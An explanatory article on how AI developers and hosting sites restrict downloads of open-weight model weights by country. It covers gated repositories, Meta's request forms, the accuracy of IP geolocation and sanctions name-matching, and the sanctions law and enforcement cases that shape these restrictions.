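# Country-based restrictions on downloading publicly released AI model weights

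## What does it mean to restrict model weights that are publicly released?

AI developers release many of their models as files that the public can download and run, but some developers and hosting websites restrict access or use by country. A company may reject a download request from Iran, a hosting website may close an account in North Korea, and a licence may grant rights only outside the European Union. These restrictions come partly from sanctions and export-control law and partly from companies' own choices. They are harder to enforce than a block on a chatbot because the files, once downloaded, work without further contact with the company that made them.

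A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that developers adjust during training until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "open-weight" if the public can download its weights. "Open source" is a narrower label, which normally also covers the training code and data and comes with broad freedom to use and share them. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, but most specialists do not count them as open source because Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions and does not publish the training code.

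*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer excludes some users, for instance by age. The paper adds that developers can hardly verify or enforce such exclusions, citing Meta's release of the first LLaMA model in March 2023 as the demonstration.

### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

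A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and people use it through an app or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can monitor usage, limit its rate, spot unusual activity, cut off a user, update the safeguards, investigate abuse or shut the model down (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). A company that decides to stop serving a country can do so within the day, and users there lose access immediately unless they disguise their location.

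Downloaded weights run on a computer that the user owns or rents, so the developer receives no requests that it could refuse. Kapoor and colleagues note that, by default, developers see none of this activity. Specialised hosting companies that run models for customers are a partial exception. They know which model each customer is using, and a developer might persuade them to do some monitoring, but no such company is involved when the model runs on a laptop.

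The developer also cannot take the files back. Platforms can delete a model from their sites, and Bengio and colleagues think that doing so significantly hinders many casual misusers. But a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere, and users can share the files directly even if the developer objects. The developer's best chance to restrict access by country is therefore at the moment of download. A researcher who downloads weights in Paris can carry them to Tehran, and copies already in a country will keep working if another government later imposes sanctions on it.

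Released weights also spread through re-uploads and derivative models. A re-upload is a copy posted by someone other than the developer, usually without the original request form. A derivative model is one made by training released weights further, compressing them or merging them with another model's weights. Someone can post a derivative, and a stranger can download it, change it again and post the result without the developer's cooperation or knowledge. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts more than two million models. According to Toh and Jain, a substantial share of the models on such sites descend from a comparatively small number of original releases. Toh and Jain oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models, so they have a reason to stress the loss of control. But Kapoor and colleagues, who see large benefits in openness, describe the same loss.

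### Platform, form and licence

Country-based restrictions can appear in three places: the platform that hosts the files, the form people use to request them, and the licence that comes with them.

The operator of a platform that hosts model weights can stop someone from downloading them from its servers by refusing the connection or suspending the account. To do this by country, the operator has to work out where the user is. One common method is IP geolocation, which estimates the country from the connection's network address. GitHub, a code-sharing site that also hosts some models, uses IP addresses and payment history, among other things, but not nationality or ethnicity. It offers no service to developers in North Korea. Developers in Iran can use all of its cloud services because GitHub obtained a licence from the US Treasury Department. GitHub sets these restrictions itself, and developers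 who post weights there cannot block other countries because GitHub.com has no setting that restricts a repository by country.

Other platform rules rely on users' promises to comply. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) requires users of the site to comply with US and other applicable export-control and sanctions law, but a user who breaks that promise can still download until somebody notices. The company reserves the right to suspend anyone at any time. When it closes an account, it tries to delete what that person posted, but not the copies that other users have made.

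A user's own government can also block a platform, even when neither the developer nor the platform restricts access. In 2023 users in China lost access to Hugging Face. ChinaTalk's *Hugging Face Blocked!* reported one user's conclusion that China's internet regulator had blocked the site, and suggested the likely reason was that models on it did not comply with Chinese rules on generative AI. To the user, this can look much like an American refusal to provide access, so anyone measuring the effect of American refusals has to separate the two.

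A developer can restrict downloads through a gated repository, a download page that releases files only to accounts whose access requests have been approved. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models* page, users must share their username and email address with the developer, who can add further questions to the request form. Approval can be automatic or manual. Meta reviews requests for Llama, which can take a few days, according to its *Hugging Face* page. A program that tries to fetch the files before approval gets an error message.

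The gate therefore blocks downloads, but only from one repository, and the developer's decision depends heavily on what applicants write about themselves. Hugging Face grants access to individuals, never to whole organisations, but one approved member of a laboratory could pass the files to every colleague, with or without permission. Applicants may not learn why they were rejected. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, a user named hallowheart, who listed the Harbin Institute of Technology in China as an affiliation, asked Meta to reopen a rejected request for its SAM 3 models. The user described the purpose as non-commercial research on robots and asked whether Meta needed more information. The post does not show whether the country, the university or something else led to the rejection.

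A licence is a legal text that sets out what a recipient may do with the weights. Some developers include a territorial clause, which grants rights only in some countries. The clause doesn't physically prevent anyone in an excluded country from running the model, but it may give the developer a legal claim against someone who ignores it. That possibility probably matters more to a company with customers and assets than to a student. Unlike the other two barriers, a licence can continue to apply to copies. Under Hugging Face's terms, material that carries a licence notice is meant to stay under that licence when other people download it or pass it on, whereas a request form applies only to downloads from the original page.

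### Sanctions and export controls

Sanctions are government prohibitions on dealing with particular territories, organisations or people, for reasons of foreign policy or national security. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers US sanctions. They bind US citizens and permanent residents everywhere, anyone inside the United States, and American companies, including their foreign branches. Some prohibitions also apply to foreigners. The broadest programmes are embargoes, which bar Americans from most dealings with a whole territory, including exports of services and technology. As of 26 October 2026, OFAC named Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Crimea and the so-called Donetsk and Luhansk People's Republics in Ukraine as embargoed. Russia was not among them, although OFAC prohibits certain categories of trade with it. Most other programmes use a sanctions list, which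 names people and organisations with whom dealings are prohibited. The best known is the US list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). OFAC makes exceptions through general licences, which anyone who meets the conditions can rely on without applying, and specific licences, which it issues to single applicants. Some programmes also exempt "information or informational materials" altogether.

Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. This licence is separate from the one a developer attaches to a model. About 95 percent of exported items do not need an export licence, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses*. The requirement depends on the item, destination, recipient and intended use, so even an ordinary product can sometimes need a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau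 of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most of the system and keeps the Entity List, which BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) describe as a list of foreign businesses, research institutions, individuals and others to whom exports of specified items need a licence. A download can count as an export because *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* defines exports to include any "transmission out of the United States", with some exceptions. Under the published exclusion, however, software and technology are outside the controls once someone has made them public without limits on further sharing.

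Roughly, officials who apply sanctions look first at the other party, while those who apply export controls look first at the product. In both systems, the outcome for a person can depend on their location, their nationality, or whether they are on a list. People often conflate these separate facts.

Embargoes apply mainly by location. GitHub warns users that travelling in a sanctioned region may affect their accounts, but says it may restore service once they leave. Nationality matters in fewer cases. The clearest is the deemed export. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States legally counts as exporting it to that person's home country, unless the person is a permanent resident. OFAC also blocks most Cuban nationals, whether or not they are listed. Listed parties are off limits wherever they are. The prohibition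 also covers any organisation in which blocked persons together own half or more, even if it isn't listed, so a name search can miss it.

| Fact about the person | Someone a rule of this kind catches | Someone similar it does not catch |
|---|---|---|
| Location (embargo on Iran) | A German engineer living in Tehran | An Iranian citizen settled in Canada |
| Nationality (deemed export) | An Iranian student on a US visa who receives controlled technology | An Iranian citizen with US permanent residence |
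| List (SDN list) | The Dubai office of a listed company | An unlisted firm next door, unless blocked persons own half of it |

### One user in an excluded country

Suppose Leila, a doctoral student in Tehran, wants a speech-recognition model whose weights an American company has released. Her connection has an Iranian network address, so the platform may block her before she sees the page. GitHub should not, because it has a US Treasury licence, but other platforms are more likely to. *The Right to Science Under Siege* (Jafarbeklou, 2026) describes repeated attempts to reach scientific and programming tools from home connections in Tehran in December 2025. Docker, a service for distributing software, refused the connection. Google's NotebookLM returned a "forbidden" error, and Google's Gemini assistant displayed a message that the country was not supported. Some services load normally but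 do not accept Iranian phone numbers for registration, so disguising the connection does not help.

If the page does open, Leila logs in, requests access and gives her country as Iran. The developer rejects her request, so she cannot download the files. Jafarbeklou argues that companies refuse Iranians far more often than the law requires. OFAC has issued General Licence D-2 to support Iranians' access to the internet, educational platforms and communication tools. Jafarbeklou says companies still stay away because they fear penalties and because distinguishing students from sanctioned organisations costs more than the Iranian market brings in. The article's screenshots are good evidence that companies refuse Iranians, but weaker evidence of why. They also concern online services, whose legal position may differ from that of downloadable weights. Jafarbeklou lists GitHub among the blocked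 sites, which does not match GitHub's own account of its service in Iran.

Leila then searches for the model's name and finds a compressed version that a stranger has posted without requiring a form. If the platform blocks her connection there too, a friend in Istanbul can download the file and send it to her. The licence may grant no rights in Iran, but she can still run the model, and the developer will probably never know.

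Whether a refusal keeps people from getting the model is a separate question from whether the law requires it. A company may be legally bound to refuse Leila even though she gets the model elsewhere an hour later, and a refusal that no law requires may stop many people because they never look for another copy.

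## How does a download form decide whom to refuse?

On Hugging Face, the developer decides who may download a gated model, and the website carries out the decision. Meta, which publishes many well-known gated models, shows applicants its questions but has not published the rule it uses to judge the answers. Outsiders have to infer that rule from the questions, the licences and the accounts of people Meta has refused.

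### From account to download

Visitors must log in to see the request form. Before they do, the page for Meta's *SAM 3.1*, a model that picks out objects in images and videos, shows a description of the model and an invitation to log in or sign up. Once logged in, they must make the request in a browser.

Under automatic approval, the default setting, Hugging Face grants access as soon as the applicant submits the form. Someone who selects Iran from a country menu would get the files like anyone else, unless the developer later removed their access. Under manual approval, the request waits until the developer accepts or rejects it.

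Under "manual" approval, a person may read each request, or the developer can write a program that retrieves the waiting requests and handles them according to conditions the developer sets. Hugging Face suggests using a program for developers with advanced compliance requirements. Its example is the first release of Llama 2, when applicants had to request access on a Meta website.

Meta approves applicants one account at a time and emails them when it does. Anyone who downloads with a program also needs an access token, a secret string that identifies their account to the site. Approval on one website may not carry over to another. Shao reported in *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face* that Meta had approved an application on its own site while the matching Hugging Face repository stayed locked.

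A refused user who returns to the model's page sees a message that the repository's authors have rejected the request. A program that tries to download the files gets error 403, the standard web response when a server understands a request but refuses it. In *Hugging Face Gated Community*, a forum thread, a user trying to run a Llama 3.2 model got this error at the configuration file, which the software needed before it could load any weights. The error message included the repository's name and the same rejection notice, but no reason. Developers can give a reason of up to 200 characters, but they don't have to.

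A refusal is also hard to undo. Under Hugging Face's original system, a rejected user could not apply for the same model again. Hugging Face has since added a reset option, which cancels the earlier decision and invites the user to apply again. Only the model's developer can use this option, so people who think Meta has refused them by mistake have to post a public appeal and hope somebody at the company reads it.

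### What Meta asks

Developers write their extra questions in a block of settings at the top of the model's description file. In one of its test repositories, Meta asks for a first name, last name, date of birth, country and affiliation, and the line "geo: ip_location" records the location of the applicant's connection. Another user's copy of the settings for Meta's *SAM 3.1* has the same fields and adds a menu of job titles, including student, AI researcher and reporter. A second test repository has nearly the same questions, with placeholders for the model and licence names. Meta therefore seems to reuse one form for many of its research releases.

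Hugging Face's instructions for developers don't include the location field's type, "ip_location". They list five types of question: a line of text, a checkbox, a date, a country menu and a menu of the developer's own options. Hugging Face therefore either has not documented "ip_location" or offers it only to some developers. Applicants probably do not have to fill anything in, since a website receives their network address with every connection. It is unclear whether Meta gets a location as precise as a city or only a country.

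Meta also takes requests on its own website through *Request Access to Llama Models*, which collects much the same information, including an email address and job title. Applicants must give their legal names and the full name of their organisation "with all corporate identifiers", meaning endings such as "Ltd" or "GmbH". Meta tells them to avoid acronyms and special characters. The instructions on Hugging Face for Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025) are nearly identical, but Meta adds that applicants cannot edit the form after submitting it, and that mistakes may prevent them from accessing "this model and others on Hugging Face". This warning suggests that Meta may apply a decision about an applicant for one model to other models.

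Each answer makes a different check possible:

| Field | Possible check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Compare it with a list of embargoed countries | The applicant can choose another country |
| Location of the connection | Compare it with the embargoed territories and with the declared country | Travel, disguised connections and database errors |
| Name and date of birth | Compare them with the people on a sanctions list | Shared names, variant spellings and false answers |
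| Affiliation | Compare it with listed organisations | Abbreviations, missing company endings and employers left out |

These are inferences about what Meta could do with the answers. The evidence that it does screen names is fairly good but indirect. The licence for its SAM models requires that a user is "not the target of Trade Controls", which gives Meta a reason to check. The date of birth is weaker evidence, because Meta could be collecting it to check that users are old enough to consent to a contract, as the Llama 4 licence requires. But an age check doesn't seem to need an employer's full corporate name.

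Differences in how a company's ending is written can cause screening software to miss a sanctioned company. In OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2019), Apple agreed to pay $466,912 over apparent violations involving SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian software company that sold apps through the App Store and was on the US sanctions list. Apple had checked its developers' names against the list, but its software failed to match "SIS DOO", the name in Apple's records, with "SIS d.o.o.", the name on the list. The ending is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd". According to OFAC, Apple did not identify the company for more than two years, although Apple's records included an address that matched the one on the list. Meta's instructions about corporate identifiers and special characters would make this kind of mistake less likely.

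Meta tells applicants that its review can take a few days, but one user in the forum thread, who reported living in the United States, described an instant rejection. If that account is right, a program made at least that decision. Meta may decide some cases automatically and review others more slowly, but one complaint is weak evidence for that.

### Checking the country and the connection

The simplest check compares the applicant's choice from the country menu with a short list and rejects anyone who has chosen, say, Iran or North Korea. Hugging Face takes its menu from ISO 3166-1, the international standard for country codes, which has no separate codes for Crimea, Donetsk or Luhansk. Three of the six territories under US embargo therefore cannot appear as choices. Someone in Crimea has to select Ukraine or Russia, and a developer who relied on the menu could not tell that person from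 an applicant in Kyiv or Moscow.

The network address is harder to misreport by accident, but it gives only an estimate of the user's location. Geolocation companies divide internet addresses into blocks and assign one location to each, which works well if the users in a block live near each other. But mobile operators often give many subscribers the same public address, and those subscribers may be spread across a large area.

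Location databases can misplace a connection by a long distance, but they rarely put it in the wrong country. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) tested four databases against 37,302 observations from 175 countries, collected from volunteers' measuring devices and from internet speed tests at schools, both with recorded coordinates. The median error was between 3 and 16 kilometres on fixed connections, depending on the database, and between 179 and 207 kilometres on mobile connections. In Asia, more than half of the estimates were off by over 100 kilometres. Even so, each database put fewer than 1% of the observations in the wrong country.

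That is accurate enough for most national embargoes, with two reservations. The first is that the 1% placed in the wrong country cluster in particular blocks of addresses, so the same people may face the error every time they apply from the same connection. Two of the databases each placed 167 satellite observations from Fiji in the United States, and others listed users in Germany as being in France.

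The other reservation is that Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared in more than one place, because those probably belonged to shared gateways or to virtual private networks (VPNs), services that route a connection through another location. Their error rate therefore describes ordinary users who are not hiding their location. A student in Tehran who connects through a VPN server in Istanbul and selects Turkey on the form would have an address that matches the selected country.

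Embargoed regions inside a country are harder to screen for. In Europe, between 9% and 20% of the location estimates were wrong by more than 100 kilometres, which is enough to place someone on the wrong side of the boundary between Crimea and the rest of southern Ukraine. The study does not give separate figures for that area, but Nabi, in *Why IP Geolocation Can't Be Trusted for Mobile Networks*, advises caution about any attempt to locate mobile connections more precisely than by country. A developer would have to accept either letting some people in the embargoed region download the weights or wrongly refusing some people nearby.

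Developers can also compare the estimated location with the declared country. If an applicant selects Turkey but the connection appears to come from Iran, the applicant could be an Iranian trying and failing to conceal their location, or a Turkish engineer on a business trip. An embargo that applies by location may cover both of them while they are in Iran. If the connection appears to come from Germany, developers can infer very little from the mismatch. Refusing every applicant with a mismatch would be crude, because an error rate of just under 1% would produce almost 10,000 mismatches among a million honest applicants at home, before counting travellers. Refusing only those whose connections appear to come from an embargoed territory would affect far fewer people.

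Hugging Face offers a built-in location block only for the European Union. A developer adds the line "extra_gated_eu_disallowed: true" to the settings, and the site then restricts users whose network addresses appear to be in an EU country. The block works only on a repository that is already gated. It is separate from the country menu, so a developer can use it without asking applicants where they live. Hugging Face documents no equivalent for Iran or any other single country, so developers have to refuse those applicants themselves.

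In *gated*, Hugging Face employee CharlieBoyer set up a test repository that combines this switch with the Llama 4 licence. This suggests that Hugging Face had Meta's licence in mind, but it doesn't show that Meta uses the switch. The switch would fit Meta's terms imperfectly, because Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* bases the EU restriction on a person's domicile or a company's principal place of business, and a network address doesn't reveal either one.

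### Matching names against a list

Names are much harder to compare than countries. A listed person's name may originally be in Arabic or Cyrillic script, and there are several ways to write it in Latin letters. An exact comparison would miss an applicant called Mohammed if the list had Muhammad. Screening programs therefore use fuzzy matching, which gives each pair of names a similarity score, usually from 0 to 100, and flags every pair that reaches a chosen threshold.

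One common method, Levenshtein distance, counts the letters that a program must insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. If *d* is that count and *L* is the length of the longer name, a simple score is

100 × (1 − *d*/*L*).

Suppose an invented person, Muhammad Karimi, is on the list and applies as Mohammed Karimi. The two spellings differ in two of 15 characters, counting the space, so they score 87. An unrelated applicant named Muhammad Kazimi would score 93, because that name differs from the listed one by only one letter. With a threshold of 90, the program would flag Kazimi but not Karimi. With a threshold of 85, it would flag both.

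Other methods correct some of these mistakes. Jaro-Winkler gives more weight to matching letters at the start of a name. Token sorting puts the words in alphabetical order before comparing them, so "Karimi Muhammad" matches "Muhammad Karimi". Phonetic methods such as Soundex compare how names sound. The free search tool for the US sanctions lists combines Soundex and Jaro-Winkler with a newer algorithm, according to OFAC's *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021).

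Every method requires choosing a threshold, and OFAC (2014) declines to recommend one, telling users to rely on their own assessment of the risk. Two developers who screen against the same list can therefore refuse different people. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) measured the effect of changing the threshold at the US Federal Reserve, using 260 names of sanctioned organisations and 429 addresses paired with easy and deliberately confusing variations. As they raised the threshold for fuzzy matching from 80 to 95, a larger share of the flags was correct, but the programs missed many more true matches.

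Language models did better in the same test. On average they produced 92% fewer false matches than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more of the true ones. They needed almost half a second for each comparison, while the fuzzy programs finished 400 comparisons in about seven milliseconds. That delay would matter less to a developer who can keep applicants waiting for days than to a bank processing payments, especially if the developer sent only the uncertain cases to the language model. But Allen and Hatfield tested organisations from ten countries, all with languages written in the Roman alphabet, so their results are relevant to the affiliation field but provide little evidence about personal names from Iran or Russia.

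For personal names, the closest evidence comes from a Turkish bank employee. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, built 12,200 fictional customers, of whom 1,200 were people on the British and EU sanctions lists. Some of these had their names exactly as listed, and others had aliases, typing errors or Turkish spellings. Fuzzy matching with a threshold of 85 gave these results:

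| How the listed person's name appeared | Share found |
|---|---|
| Exactly as listed | 100% |
| Under a listed alias | 100% |
| With the words reordered or one dropped | 100% |
| With one or two typing errors | 99% |
| Turkish version of a Cyrillic name | 90.5% |
| Turkish spelling of an Arabic-origin name | 69% |

So the method is good at catching typing errors but often misses legitimate differences in transliteration. Someone listed as Abd al-Rahman whose Turkish papers say Abdurrahman could follow Meta's instructions exactly and still not be matched to the list. Adding a second program, which compares names using numerical representations produced by a language model, raised the share of Arabic-origin names matched to only 74%.

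### Why most flagged applicants are innocent

Even a very accurate screen will mostly flag the wrong people if few applicants are on a sanctions list. Suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them from listed people. A screen that catches 99% of the listed people and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else would flag 99 listed people and about 5,000 others. These numbers are invented, and the 99% is high given Huyut's results for transliterated names.

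The screen flags 99 of the 100 listed people and about 5,000 of the other 999,900 applicants (0.5%). If the developer rejects everyone flagged, it wrongly refuses about 50 people for each person it correctly refuses. If an employee instead spends five minutes on each of the roughly 5,100 flags, the work takes about 425 hours, or more than ten weeks of full-time labour.

A date of birth lets a reviewer clear a namesake, such as an applicant born in 1994 when the listed person was born in 1961. In Huyut's test, fuzzy matching alone flagged about 136 innocent customers for every 1,000 people screened. A rule that cleared anyone whose birth date conflicted with the list cut that to 24, a fall of 82%. Both rates are far higher than a developer should expect, because Huyut filled the test with namesakes and near-namesakes. A date check could well clear a larger share of innocent applicants in practice,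 because many of the test's innocent customers shared a listed person's birth date by design, which would seldom happen among real applicants.

Applying the 82% reduction to the invented example gives a sense of scale, as does changing the number of listed applicants:

| Case (1,000,000 requests) | Listed people flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only, 100 listed applicants | 99 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
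| Names and birth dates, 100 listed applicants | 99 | 900 | 9.9% |
| Names only, 10 listed applicants | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

The last of the three cases may be the most realistic, since people on sanctions lists have little reason to identify themselves on a form. The number of false matches barely changes when fewer listed people apply, because it depends on the total number of applicants.

The date check has to allow for small errors. In Huyut's test, a rule that accepted only exact dates missed 49% of the listed people whom the name search had found, because half of the listed customers had a slightly wrong date, such as a swapped day and month. A more tolerant rule missed none, after Huyut excluded 21 customers whose dates a programming mistake had changed too much. Three language models given the same written policy sent fewer innocent customers for further review, between 0.6 and 17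 per 1,000, but wrongly cleared about 2% of the listed people.

Meta's forms have no field for an identity document, such as the passport a bank can use to check a name and birth date. A listed person can therefore enter an invented name and birthday and match nothing on the list. If an honest applicant is refused for sharing a listed person's name, they cannot edit Meta's form on Hugging Face after submitting it, and they can apply again only if Meta resets the first request.

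## What do sanctions laws require of a download page?

US sanctions law prohibits Americans from supplying certain places and people, but it does not require developers to put a request form in front of model weights. Each company must work out how to comply. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) recommends that companies match their precautions to their own risks, but the agency's basic requirement is only that they not violate its sanctions programmes. A developer who posts weights without a form faces legal risk if someone in Tehran downloads them and no exemption or licence covers the download.

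### What the prohibitions cover

The Iran regulations prohibit Americans from exporting, selling or supplying goods, technology or services to Iran, directly or indirectly. Supplying includes giving away, so being free doesn't exempt a download. The regulations also cover shipments to another country if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that they are intended specifically for Iran. A developer has reason to know if someone in Istanbul writes on the download form that the model is for a colleague in Tehran, but probably doesn't if that person leaves it out.

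OFAC blocks some organisations because of who owns them, even if they are not on its SDN list, so a developer cannot identify them by searching the list. For example, if one listed person owns 30% of a laboratory and another owns 20%, OFAC blocks the laboratory under its 50 Percent Rule. Applicants give their employer's name on Meta's form but not the names of its shareholders, so a developer would need ownership records from elsewhere to identify such a laboratory. OFAC's lists also generally omit many members and agencies of the governments it sanctions.

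In many cases a company is strictly liable, meaning it can owe a civil penalty even if it did not know, and had no reason to know, that its conduct was prohibited. As of January 2025, the maximum was $377,700 per violation under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most sanctions programmes. OFAC usually has ten years to bring a case. It considers what the company knew, the harm caused and the precautions taken, and can close a case with a warning letter or no action at all. A download form can therefore reduce the chance of a violation and the likely penalty, but the developer can still be held liable.

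A company that rejects a transaction because of sanctions must report it to OFAC within ten business days. OFAC's guide doesn't make clear whether a refused request for a free file counts as a rejected transaction. If it does, a company that publishes a popular gated model could have to file many reports.

### The embargoed territories in late 2026

The United States ended its embargo on Syria in 2025, so in late 2026 only Cuba, Iran, North Korea and the three regions of Ukraine were still embargoed. On 23 May 2025, OFAC issued a general licence that allowed most of the transactions its Syrian regulations had prohibited. President Trump then revoked the six executive orders underlying those regulations, effective 1 July 2025. Americans still may not deal with blocked persons in Syria, apart from those the general licence named, but they no longer have to refuse people for living in Syria.

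Other restrictions on Syria, including export controls, did not all end at the same time, and companies can be slow to update their lists. In July 2026, GitHub listed Syria as a prohibited destination for Enterprise Server, a version of its software that customers install on their own machines. On the same page, GitHub did not include Syria in the equivalent list for its Copilot coding assistant or in its list of territories under US sanctions.

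Sanctions on Cuba, by contrast, became stricter. An executive order in May 2026 created a second Cuba programme, which OFAC described as separate from the existing embargo and additional to it. OFAC tightened the embargo itself on 30 September. The changes explained in OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) concern conferences, educational travel, bank accounts, international transfers and dealings with certain Cuban entities, not software downloads.

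### Are free weights "informational materials"?

The best argument for letting anyone download public weights is that Congress has exempted them from sanctions. IEEPA bars the president from regulating or prohibiting exports of "information or informational materials". The Trading with the Enemy Act, the older statute behind the Cuba embargo, contains a matching exemption. Because the exemption is in the statutes, OFAC can interpret it narrowly but cannot remove it by rewriting its regulations.

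OFAC repeats the exemption in its regulations for individual programmes. The version reproduced in Syfert's *31 C.F.R. § 539.204* covers exports to any country, "whether commercial or otherwise, regardless of format or medium of transmission", and transactions "directly incident" to them. According to CustomsMobile's *Information or informational materials*, the definition of protected materials in the Iran regulations "includes, but is not limited to" publications, films, photographs, tapes, compact disks, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds, so materials not on the list can also qualify.

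Model weights are not among the rule's examples, so a developer has to argue by analogy. A weights file is a finished set of numbers that the developer publishes in the same form for everyone, like a book of mathematical tables. The rule applies regardless of format, and people have long distributed programs as well as text on CD-ROMs. On this view, a researcher in Tehran who downloads the file receives a publication.

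One objection is that weights are more like software than like a film, because people run them to transcribe speech or write code, and OFAC treats much software differently from films. The Iran regulations, as FindLaw reproduced them in June 2026, do not exempt transactions connected with exporting "software subject to the Export Administration Regulations", the main US export-control rules. OFAC amended the Iran regulations on 30 September, but the amendment has no obvious bearing on this exemption. Mr. Sanctions' *Assorted OFAC regulatory amendments, updated Cuba Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) quotes the amendment's stated purpose as incorporating a 2020 order on sanctions against further sectors of Iran's economy.

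This limit may not apply to public weights, because the published exclusion removes software that anyone can obtain and share from those same export-control rules. Weights that meet its conditions are not "subject to" the rules. OFAC's regulations for another programme, aimed at drug traffickers, provide some support. *OFAC 31 CFR 536.306* excludes certain export-controlled items from its definition of informational material, including software "that is not publicly available". That wording would make little sense if software could never be informational material. The regulation also suggests that the exemption can protect exports to listed parties, since the programme works by naming people and organisations. But the wording comes from a different programme, and OFAC could read the Iran regulations more strictly.

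A developer that adds a request form to comply with sanctions may weaken its best argument that sanctions do not apply. That argument depends on the weights being public, which is harder to show if the developer reviews applicants and rejects some of them.

In any case, the exemption would not cover everything that many developers do for their users. OFAC excludes advance payments for materials that do not yet exist, as well as services to market, produce or help create them. Letting an Iranian university download a finished model may be exempt, but training a special version for that university almost certainly is not. It would also be hard to argue that answering technical questions from the university's engineers is part of publishing a file.

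Whether the exemption covers model weights is unsettled. A cautious company could ask OFAC for written guidance or a specific licence, but both take time and the answer could be unwelcome. A company loses very little by refusing Iranian applicants, so few have a commercial reason to test whether the exemption applies.

### Licences for software and internet services

Even if weights are not exempt, a general licence may cover some of them. OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024) moved the terms of General Licence D-2 into the permanent regulations as section 560.540. The section authorises software that enables services connected with communicating over the internet, as well as certain other software and hardware on a list OFAC publishes.

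A developer could plausibly argue that a small translation model built into a messaging app enables communication. The argument is much weaker for an image model such as Meta's SAM 3.1, and a general-purpose language model falls somewhere between the two.

Section 560.540 may help the platform more than the developer. It authorises cloud-based services that support any other transaction "authorized or exempt under the Regulations", subject to conditions. If weights are exempt as informational materials, a website that stores them and delivers them to Iranians could be providing such a service. On that reading, the platform's legal position would depend largely on whether the weights are exempt.

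The permissions for other territories differ. OFAC's Cuba regulations have authorised a range of internet services and some software, and OFAC confirmed in May 2024 that this included some services for developing software that improves the free flow of information. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, OFAC has also explained that an internet company using the Cuba authorisation may reasonably rely on what customers tell it in the ordinary course of business, unless it knows or has reason to know that a transaction is not authorised. If OFAC took the same approach to weights, a developer could generally accept an applicant's answers unless the applicant's network address contradicted them.

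For Crimea, CustomsMobile's *Exportation of certain services and software incident to internet-based communications* reproduces a licence for services such as email, social networking and blogging, provided they are widely available to the public at no cost. Free weights meet that condition, but downloading a model is not obviously personal communication.

### Penalties for ignoring a user's location

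OFAC's cases show how it treats companies that could have found out where their users were. Its settlement with SAP, a German business software company, is the closest case to a download page. OFAC (2021) found 190 apparent violations between 2013 and 2018, worth about $3.7 million: 13 sales of software licences, 169 of maintenance and updates, and eight of cloud subscriptions. SAP's resellers sold the software to companies in third countries, which passed it on to users in Iran. SAP delivered the software from servers in the United States, so US law applied to the sales.

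SAP did not screen customers' IP addresses, so it could not tell which country they were downloading from. Its own auditors identified this gap in 2006, 2007, 2010 and 2014, and the board heard about it in 2010. The American company that delivered SAP's downloads could screen by location years before SAP began doing so in 2015. SAP later confirmed from the IP addresses in its records that people in Iran had been downloading the software.

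Downloads far outnumbered sales. Dechert's *U.S. Government Targets Foreign Cloud and Software Service Provider* reports that the Justice Department counted over 20,000 prohibited releases, including routine patches. Most went to 14 Iranian front companies in the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and Malaysia. Blocking Iranian IP addresses would not necessarily have stopped a front company from downloading the software in Dubai. To prevent that, SAP needed to investigate its resellers, some of which advertised ties to Iranian companies on their websites.

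OFAC set its settlement with SAP at $2,132,174, far below the legal maximum of $56 million, partly because SAP had reported the violations itself. OFAC treated this sum as paid because SAP was paying a larger amount to the Justice and Commerce departments. The Commerce Department's share was $3.29 million, and SAP also agreed to three audits over three years, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *SAP Resolves Allegations Of Export Control Law Violations* (2021). The combined penalties were over $8 million, according to Willkie's *Software company reaches global resolution with DOJ, OFAC and BIS* (2021).

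The SAP case is a limited guide to free weights, because SAP was selling commercial software and some of its managers knew it was going to Iran. But OFAC addressed its advice to any global company that provides software online, including through "direct downloads", and said that screening will generally include identifying and blocking IP addresses. A developer of open-weight models could reasonably conclude that OFAC expects at least this level of screening.

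In its settlement with ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange, OFAC (2025) found that the company had traded $12.6 million in digital assets with users in Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, in 17,183 transactions between 2016 and 2018. Nearly all of the transactions involved Iran. ShapeShift had IP addresses for at least some users and conceded that it collected no other indication of location, but it did not use the addresses for screening until after OFAC sent it a subpoena. The penalty calculation started at $39.5 million, but OFAC accepted $750,000, largely because the company had closed and had little money left.

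ShapeShift was incorporated in Switzerland, but OFAC treated it as American because its headquarters and operations were in Denver. An AI company run from San Francisco would still be subject to the rules if it published its weights through a subsidiary that was Swiss only on paper. Lifting an embargo also does not excuse earlier violations. Four months after authorising most dealings with Syria, OFAC still counted 272 earlier Syrian transactions against ShapeShift.

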